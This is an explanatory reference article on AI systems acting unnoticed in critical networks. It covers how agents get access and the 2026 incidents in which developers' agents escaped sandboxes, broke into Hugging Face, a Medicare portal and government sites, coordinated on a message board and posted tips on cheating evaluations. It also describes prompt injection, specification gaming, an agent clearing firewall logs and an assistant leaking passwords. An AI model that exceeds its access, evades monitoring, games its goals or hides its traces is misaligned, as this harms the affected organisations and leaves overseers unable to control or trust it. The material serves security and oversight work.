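# Unnoticed AI action in financial, hospital, power and military networks

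## What does it mean for an AI system to be inside a critical network?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as power grids, hospitals, payment systems and military communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. The organisations that run these systems have relied on automation for decades, and some are now adding AI systems that choose and carry out steps without a person approving each one. An AI system's action is unnoticed when the people responsible for the network do not know it happened, do not recognise that an AI system took it, or do not recognise that it was unauthorised. An action is unauthorised if it goes beyond what the AI system's operator or the owner of the affected network permitted.

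Whether military networks count as critical infrastructure depends on the definition. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recognises 16 sectors, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduces in its 2023 guide to industrial security. They include financial services, healthcare, energy and the defence industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the armed forces, but not the forces' own networks. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risk in infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, instead defines critical infrastructure by consequence. Its definition includes any system whose disruption would significantly affect national security, which covers military networks.

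### The four networks

A financial network consists of banks' ledgers, the payment systems that carry money between banks, the exchanges where traders buy and sell, and the clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a trade until both have paid. Almost all of it is data, so changing a record can move money without anything physical happening.

A hospital network connects patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, and pharmacy orders to bedside devices such as infusion pumps and heart monitors. The building also has its own equipment, such as ventilation, door locks and backup power.

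A power network runs from generating stations through high-voltage transmission lines and substations to the local lines that reach homes. Control centres monitor and adjust it through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which collect readings from remote sites and send commands back. In the United States, according to NIST, thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives operate parts of one interconnected system.

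Military networks carry orders, intelligence and sensor data, and they also handle supply, maintenance and personnel. Ships, aircraft and weapons have their own computers, and bases often use civilian electricity and telephone lines.

### From office computers down to machines

Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, records and accounts. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. According to NIST, OT exists in all 16 sectors, since the term covers building controls and door-access systems as well as turbines and pipelines. A bank has some OT in the cooling plant of its data centre, though its main business runs on IT.

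Office systems and industrial control systems have different priorities. When an office server malfunctions, a technician can restart it, usually causing only a delay. A controller that runs a continuous process may be unsafe to restart while the process is running, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. A fault in the controller can injure people or wreck equipment.

Engineers often describe a site's systems with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the machinery up to the office. In guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA uses the model to list what AI might do at each level.

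| Level | What is there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT, planning, company-wide analysis | Language models and agents that improve workflows; detection of threats across IT and OT data |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past operating data, production management | Models that predict when equipment needs maintenance; recommendations to operators |
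| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment faults and alert staff |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that switch and regulate equipment | Light, pre-trained models for fault detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Mainly a source of data for models at other levels |

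These levels used to be much better separated. Early OT ran on specialised hardware with little connection to anything outside the plant. Companies have since linked it to their business systems and opened it to remote maintenance, which has created paths from the office to the machinery.

Many of the controllers at the bottom of these networks still carry out any correctly formed command that reaches them. The designers of the older protocols (the rules by which devices exchange messages) built them for reliability on isolated networks and assumed that anyone who could send a message was entitled to. NIST warns that many operational technology (OT) protocols have no authentication, so the receiving device doesn't check who sent a message. Most also have no built-in way to check whether a message was altered in transit.

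Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but operators have reasons not to use them. CISA interviewed owners and operators in energy, water, transport, chemicals and food for guidance it issued in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, they reported that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Certain protective messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators worried that a weak processor could not compute a digital signature in that time. Some feared that an expired security certificate would cause a device to discard a safety message. Meanwhile, an intruder can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit", according to CISA, as quoted by MeriTalk.

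Operators replace operational technology (OT) slowly. NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for typical IT. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes lifecycles of decades and says OT often has minimal logging. Investigators use logs, the stored records of actions on a system, to reconstruct events. If an AI system is connected to such equipment, the controller trusts its commands as it does any other sender's, cannot distinguish them from an engineer's, and may keep no record of either.

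### Control programs, predictive models and agents

People use "AI" for very different kinds of software, and the differences decide what can go wrong.

A fixed control program follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as opening a valve when pressure passes a limit. The same readings always produce the same command, and an inspector can read the rules before the program runs. A predictive model learns a pattern from past data and returns a score or a forecast, such as the probability that a generator will fail within 30 days. The forecast may be wrong, and someone may connect it to an automatic response, but the model only returns a number. Its designers know in advance what form the output will take and where it will go.

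An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, without approval of each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes the components. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret written instructions and produce written answers. Tools are the other software the agent can operate, such as a database, an email account or a scheduling system. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or tasks. Privileges determine what an account or agent may read, change or run.

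These components work in a loop. The model reads the goal and the available information about the current situation, then picks an action. A tool carries out the action, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. The loop continues until the model marks the work as done or a limit stops it. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the task. The person who sets the goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server" (an example from ASD's ACSC), does not write out the steps and may never see them. One successful test does not guarantee that the agent will act the same way next time, because engineers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA points out, and the same input can lead to different outputs.

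Of the four components, privileges most affect how much harm is possible. A model with read-only access can summarise maintenance reports, but the same model could rewrite the maintenance schedule if it had permission to change it. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox in the organisation when it needs only one.

Whether an AI system is inside a network depends more on its access than on its location. A model running in a supplier's data centre on another continent can be inside a hospital's network if it has an account there. An AI system without permission to change anything can still have effects if somebody with permission follows its advice.

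### What these networks use now

OT ordinarily runs on fixed control programs, as do some of the systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. Predictive models are not new either, and CISA lists machine learning among the techniques that infrastructure engineers have used for many years. It says predictive models are typically found in levels 0 to 3 and language models in the business networks above, where they may work on data exported from OT. Suppliers are blurring that boundary somewhat by selling OT devices with AI already built in, including models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency.

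There is less evidence on agents. ASD's ACSC states that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities, but it gives no figures. Thapa and colleagues report growing deployment of general-purpose AI, in which they include agents, in settings that support energy, healthcare and finance. They add that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing.

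The agencies are well placed to know whether agents are present in infrastructure and defence, so their statement is good evidence that they are, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many hospitals, banks or grid operators have given an agent permission to change something. CISA's list by level doesn't help much with that estimate because it mixes "established and potential" uses. It also concerns OT, which makes it a weak guide to banking in particular. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, although the same document opens by reporting that agents already support mission-critical ones.

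### A maintenance assistant at a grid operator

Thapa and colleagues consider a hypothetical company that runs high-voltage lines and buys an AI assistant from a supplier to help with incidents, maintenance planning and operating decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and the company's own procedures. To extend their case slightly, suppose the assistant can also change entries in the maintenance schedule. The schedule matters because neighbouring lines have to carry the load when a line is out of service for repair.

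The assistant could do harm by mistake. It might read an outdated note on the grid's layout and book two lines for repair on the same morning, although each is the other's backup. Human staff make such mistakes too, and NIST's example of an accidental threat is an operator who types 100 instead of 10 when setting a machine. Language models also have a characteristic error of filling gaps in their information with plausible inventions.

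The case is different when an attacker directs the assistant, because someone outside intends the result. In Thapa and colleagues' scenario, an adversary tampers with a source that the assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The attacker never touches the grid's controls, and the assistant works as its supplier built it to.

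The remaining source of harm is the pursuit of an assigned goal by means nobody approved. For example, managers might ask the assistant to reduce the number of overdue inspections, and it postpones the due dates. The number falls, but the transformers go uninspected. Researchers call this specification gaming. ASD's ACSC describes a similar case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. Unlike an error, this behaviour succeeds by the measure the assistant was given. No attacker is involved, and the assistant need not have hostile motives.

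A power company may have an AI system in its network without knowing it. A supplier might have added an assistant in an update to the planning software, or an engineer might be pasting grid notes into a public chatbot to draft the week's plan. The second is an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools inside an organisation that has neither approved nor recorded them.

Or the company may know about the assistant but not everything it does. The company bought it to answer questions, and nobody has noticed that it also edits due dates, because the scheduling software keeps only the latest date. ASD's ACSC notes that an agent's tools may operate outside what its owner monitors, and that agents can start secondary tasks that operators do not always see.

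Finally, staff may see the action but mistake it for something else. If the assistant works through a human planner's account, the log shows the planner moving the dates, and a colleague who reads it sees routine work. Even if the log correctly names the assistant, the reader may wrongly assume that somebody approved the change. ASD's ACSC describes the same problem in a hypothetical purchasing department, where an intruder uses a trusted agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out the actions, which delays discovery.

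Any of the three sources of harm can occur together with any of these failures to notice. A booking error can sit in the log under a planner's name for weeks, and an attacker can work through a chatbot that the company does not know its engineers use. The physical result may be the same in every case. For example, two lines that should never be out of service together may be out on the same morning. Unless a record shows what the assistant read and changed, an investigator has little way to tell whether the cause was a mistake, an attack or a shortcut.

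## How could an AI system get into such a network?

An operator can install an AI system in a critical network, a supplier can build one into a product used there, or an employee can start using one without permission. An attacker can also bring one in, and an AI agent can stray in from a test or another organisation's systems. The route largely determines who knows the system is there and which records could later show what it did.

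### The operator deploys it

When an operator installs an agent itself, at least the project team knows that it exists. There is normally a contract, an account for the agent, and a list of its initial permissions. Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until 2024, writes in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that hospitals use agents in patient routing and medication management, and that financial firms use them for loan approvals and real-time trading. Her article is an opinion piece and does not count the organisations involved, so it is better evidence of what agents do than of how common they are.

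The list of permissions can soon be out of date. An agent's access may also grow beyond what its task requires, which is called scope creep. An administrator may grant too much access at the start to save trouble, or the agent may inherit rights from a role created for another purpose.

Guidance from ASD's ACSC uses a hypothetical purchasing department to show how excessive access can let an intruder control contracts and payments. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and stored contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which nobody had considered a serious risk. Through that tool, the attacker can use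 all of the agent's access without setting off an alert.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, in which a trusted program uses its own authority to do something that the requester is not allowed to do. It works because the payment system checks whether the agent may approve payments but not who asked it to. The requester can also be an employee. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write to any file on company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it, in one request, to install an update and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both. The deletion is unauthorised, although the agent's permissions allow it, and it destroys part of the record an investigator would need.

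A disputed case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows how such permissions can matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person.

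Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It argued that any other developer tool, or an employee with the same role working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. It has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything.

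The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Both accounts of the December interruption describe excessive permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it is right that an ordinary script could have done the same damage with them. But someone would have had to write the deletion into that script, whereas the newspaper reported that the engineers allowed the agent to make changes and the agent itself chose deletion. The engineers knew the agent was there, but the public evidence doesn't settle how much it contributed, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon was defending a tool it sells.

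An agent may also contribute to a failure without changing anything itself. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that crashes of Amazon's retail website stemmed from "inaccurate advice" an AI agent took from an old wiki. Amazon disputed the wider coverage, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that a user error caused it, though its systems should have limited the effects.

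### A supplier adds it

A hospital can buy a scheduling system that contains no AI, and the supplier can add an AI assistant in the next update. The hospital's purchasing or IT staff may know if they read the release notes, but ward staff might just see a new button. The assistant may be able to read whatever the scheduling system can read, and its activity may appear in the log under the product's name.

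An operator that buys an AI product also takes on the supply chain behind it. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including its training data, the model, the documents it draws on, the cloud provider and the channels that deliver updates. The operator may have a contract with only one of the companies involved. Some tools and agents also load new software packages while they run, as ASD's ACSC notes, so the version the operator checked before purchase may differ from the one running a month later.

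ASD's ACSC gives the example of an organisation's agent that sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up. It does not review the component's privileges properly, so it does not know how much the component can do. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on earlier permission checks, although sensitive functions should require a new check for every request. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then reach those that handle billing and refunds.

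The supplier can lose control of its own product as well. In 2025 malicious instructions turned up in an extension that connects Amazon Q to a widely used code editor. TechTarget reports that AWS attributed this to overly broad permissions on an access token, a digital key that software uses to identify itself. An operator using a compromised product may not know anything is wrong until the supplier tells it. The guidance says compromised outside components can be very hard to detect because it is difficult to see how agentic systems work internally.

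### Staff use it without approval

Shadow AI is AI that employees use without their organisation's knowledge. Thapa and colleagues describe staff in critical infrastructure using public AI tools to troubleshoot, write code, analyse incidents and support operating decisions. An engineer who has an hour to fix a failing pump controller has an obvious reason to paste the error message into a chatbot.

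The chatbot has no account on the plant's network. Its answer reaches the network when the engineer copies a suggested command or setting into a system they are entitled to change, and the plant's log records a change by the engineer. The conversation is on the AI company's servers, perhaps under a personal account. If the engineer used a work computer, the organisation may have a record of a visit to the chatbot's website, but not necessarily of what the engineer asked. An unapproved agent on a work computer is a greater risk, since it may be able to open files and run commands with the employee's privileges.

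Shadow AI is hard to measure. No inventory lists it, and surveys count only people who know their employer has not approved the tool and admit to using it. Network traffic records miss questions typed into a personal phone. Even an accurate figure for office workers would be a poor guide to use in control rooms or operating theatres, where the work and the rules are different. The extent of unapproved use in the four networks is uncertain, and an organisation that has found no such use may still have some.

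There is some related evidence on whether people check what AI tools produce. SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers for a January 2026 report. According to TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells software for scanning code, so it has a commercial interest in that result, and many of the respondents may have been using approved tools. Still, if developers who distrust AI code do not always check it, an unapproved chatbot's suggestion could plausibly reach a working system unchecked.

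### An attacker brings it in

An attacker's AI model can send requests and commands over the internet from a computer elsewhere, so the victim's log may show traffic from an unfamiliar address but no sign that an AI system chose the steps. The company that supplies the model may find out if it examines how customers use it. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly 30 organisations this way in September 2025, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025).

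In October 2026, Reuters described a hacking campaign that one person had left almost entirely to AI agents, in a story NDTV ran as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was looking for copies of Cairn, an open-source platform on which AI agents work together on a problem, that were exposed to the internet. Starting around 2 October, he found about two dozen being used maliciously. Their users had accidentally left them exposed, so he could watch the attacks as they happened.

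The most prolific user, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September by targeting online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The user's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100, typically after about 23 hours of work on each. Fagerland had assumed that such agents would need some supervision, but concluded from this campaign that they did not.

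He estimated the cost at about $5,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge, or $50 for each successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that this is not a confirmed bill. The estimate fits the figures in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian account of NorForge's findings. That article reports more than 1,100 attack projects at an average of about $5 each, including failures, so an attacker can afford to fail nine times out of ten.

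The number of victims is less certain than the number of attempts. Reuters identified companies from the attacker's own Cairn activity, and The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions, as iXBT notes. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website, and two smaller businesses acknowledged that the attacker had compromised them. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the attacker had taken.

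None of the companies Reuters named is a hospital, bank or grid operator, and access to a public website may not give access to the systems that matter most. Fagerland thought the aim was to keep access to shops and their payment systems for later use. He also saw another Cairn user steal a lot of credit card data, and a third try to use agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

Attackers had already used AI against organisations closer to the four networks. Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* reports that one person used Anthropic's Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, including a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. The stolen data included financial records and defence files subject to government controls. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that a single attacker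 used AI tools to compromise nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026.

Victims may learn of such an intrusion from an outsider. Fagerland was working with Reuters to notify the companies in the Cairn records, which he could do only because the attacker had left a control panel exposed.

Attackers can also use an agent that the victim installed. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent treats them as part of its task. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that monitors incoming email and downloads malicious software after reading instructions to do so in a message. The operator then knows the agent is present, but not whose instructions it is following.

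### It arrives uninvited

An AI agent can reach a network that nobody meant it to enter. AI companies test agents in sandboxes, environments that restrict access to the internet and other resources, and PBS reports that some agents have broken out of them. An agent with permission to browse the web can reach outside systems without breaking out. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents with this permission that misused other organisations' websites. Outside researchers later found traces of the agents on those sites.

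The agent starts with the same access as any member of the public and gains more if it finds a password or a security flaw. The developer knows that it started the agent but may not know where the agent has gone. The owner of the network the agent reaches has no reason to expect it and may mistake it for an ordinary visitor or a human intruder. The most useful record, showing the agent's task and the steps it took, is probably on the developer's computers, where the network's owner cannot read it.

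### How the routes compare

An AI system can get in through a combination of routes, as when an attacker takes over an assistant that a supplier added. The first sign of trouble may then point to the wrong route.

| Route | Who knows | Usual privileges | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator deploys it | The project team and administrators, though their list of permissions may be old | Those of its own account or of the engineer running it, often more than the task needs | An unexpected change or outage under a trusted account |
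| A supplier adds it | The supplier, and perhaps the buyer's purchasing or IT staff | Those of the product that contains it | A new feature, a line in the release notes, or a warning from the supplier |
| Staff use it without approval | The employee, and perhaps close colleagues | None for a chatbot; the employee's own for an agent on a work computer | Traffic to an AI service, or an odd error in the employee's work |
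| An attacker brings it in | The attacker, and sometimes the company that supplies the model | A public visitor's at first, then those of any account or agent it takes over | Unfamiliar commands or files on a server, or a call from an outside researcher |
| It arrives uninvited | The developer, if it reviews its own records | A public visitor's, and more if it finds a password or flaw | Unexplained traffic or changes to a website, or a report from outside researchers |

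## Have AI agents already acted unnoticed in real systems?

AI agents entered other organisations' systems without permission several times in 2026, and in some cases weeks or months passed before anyone noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic had built most of these agents and were training or testing them at the time. For several cases, we now know when the agents acted, when somebody noticed, and when the affected organisation found out. These dates are the best evidence so far of how quickly people detect such actions.

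### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Smaller incidents had occurred over the previous two months, and OpenAI staff had seen some of them.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, where they could download software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 12 May lacked a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board that no engineer had planned.

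On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet, which their sandbox was supposed to prevent. Other agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

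On 11 June OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model that could read the notes on the server, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Willison's account draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

By 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, had gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

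The agents' activity continued for another week and overloaded the server late on 4 July. When responders investigated the outage on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with new restrictions. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its significance.

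OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. They searched Hugging Face for material related to their test and broke into its systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

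OpenAI did not detect any of this while it was happening. The discovery began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to a break-in it had disclosed on 16 July. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI had previously contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

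METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI says it has since introduced monitoring that examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert of 27 June also reached staff, and they let the run continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

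### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, after its own AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company found the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection probably took no more than five days.

The company could tell that an AI system was responsible. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, and the attacker had carried out thousands of separate actions from a changing set of short-lived sandboxes. But it could not tell which model the agents were using. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It did not know that a developer's test had gone wrong, and it reported the matter to law enforcement.

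For four days after that disclosure, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attack by an unknown AI system, while OpenAI had the records of the agents responsible but did not know they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies made the connection only because OpenAI asked for help with stolen credentials.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed.

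The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42am on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

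The agency therefore received notice 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives 84 days, probably because it counts from the US date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email (10 September).

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia rated the impact as low. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, but should have told the agency much sooner.

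### A German wiki and government websites

Outsiders found some of the other activity. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used it to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the posts. Fortune also reported that, days later, the same researchers identified more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data.

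OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki case. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed it the day after discovery. It considered the wiki case an example of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a developer intended), similar to examples it had already published. A website's operator, though, may care less about this distinction than about being told that thousands of automated posts came from an AI company's tests.

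US government sites also received unexpected visits during the summer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes three cases:

- An agent used login credentials it had found online to get data from the Census Bureau. The data was already public.
- Agents shared public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, on an online forum.
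- An agent tried to hack the Education Department's civil rights website and failed. OpenAI confirmed the first two cases but was still investigating this one.

Transluce, an AI research organisation, revealed the attempt on the Education Department. Its report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), also describes a failed attempt against Canada's national archive and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several US departments and five states. The researchers used public records of web requests and found no case in which an agent obtained non-public information. Transluce cautioned that some of the wider activity could not be clearly attributed to OpenAI (Outlook India, *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*).

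OpenAI denied that the three federal cases were breaches and said it had notified the agencies in recent weeks. The Education Department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of an effect on its website or databases. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations about various cases, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. By 6 October, it had notified more than 100.

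### Anthropic and the outside testers

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to check its own records. It found that its Claude models had three times reached the open internet from misconfigured cybersecurity tests and entered real systems without authorisation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

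Anthropic disclosed the three cases on 30 July. If the earliest breach was in April, the disclosure came 91 to 120 days later. The company had scanned 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what models wrote and did, but later admitted that the scan had missed a fourth case, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports. So a developer may search a complete record of a breach and still miss the breach.

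Organisations that test models for developers have had incidents too. On 28 July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, OpenAI reports. The agents had put attack code on the public internet, but their set-up did not work. A day later the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in another set of hacking tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), AISI also reported that an Anthropic model had used social engineering (manipulating people to get help or access). Metz and colleagues also list Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models have carried out hacks.

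### Reports since the summer

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. That week it also disclosed 53 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites.

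Reports from October and November mostly add details about the earlier cases. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists among the year's incidents one in which an agent altered a third party's database. Altered data could be more serious for a hospital or bank than copied data, because staff may act on a false record before they learn it was changed.

A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to check some proposed software changes. To find one access token, the assistant read an entire file containing production passwords and sent its contents to an outside AI service. It did this in 10 sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*. NordLayer, which reported the case, discovered it with its own AI-monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the story.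 But the case arose during routine work rather than a test of the assistant's hacking skills.

### How long detection took

The table covers agents that AI developers or outside testers were running. A dash means that no reliable date is available.

| Case | Date of action | Noticed, and by whom | Affected party told | Delay from action | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, about 13–16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI to make the link | Credentials, private data and four code repositories taken |
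| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September | Up to 54 days to notice; 83 days to notify | Non-public files read; no sign of access to patient records |
| German wiki | – | OpenAI, on an undisclosed date; outside researchers, by 4 September | – | – | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| US government sites | Summer | OpenAI and outside researchers, by September | By late September | Weeks to months | Public data accessed by unintended means; one failed hacking attempt |
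| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | – | 91–120 days to public disclosure for a breach in April | Three organisations entered; malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| UK AISI's tests | – | UK AISI, 28 July | – | Contained about an hour after detection | Attack code placed online, but the set-up failed |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI, the same day | – | Alert within 15 minutes; stopped about two and a half hours later | Queries to an outside chatbot |

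Detection was fastest in the OpenAI training run, where monitoring caught the model while it was still active. The longest delays were in cases that developers found by searching old records. Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have detected a break-in before the developer did, and it runs a large technical platform with its own AI-assisted monitoring. A small hospital or rural power company would probably be worse at detecting one.

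Monitoring worked at UK AISI and in the September training run, and it produced a useful alert at OpenAI on 27 June. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* is therefore too sweeping in claiming that monitoring, as well as controls, was lacking in all the documented cases. The failure at OpenAI was in deciding what to do after the alert. In the terms of this reference, staff had seen the agents' activity but had not recognised how far it went beyond what the company permitted.

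### Whether the agents went "rogue"

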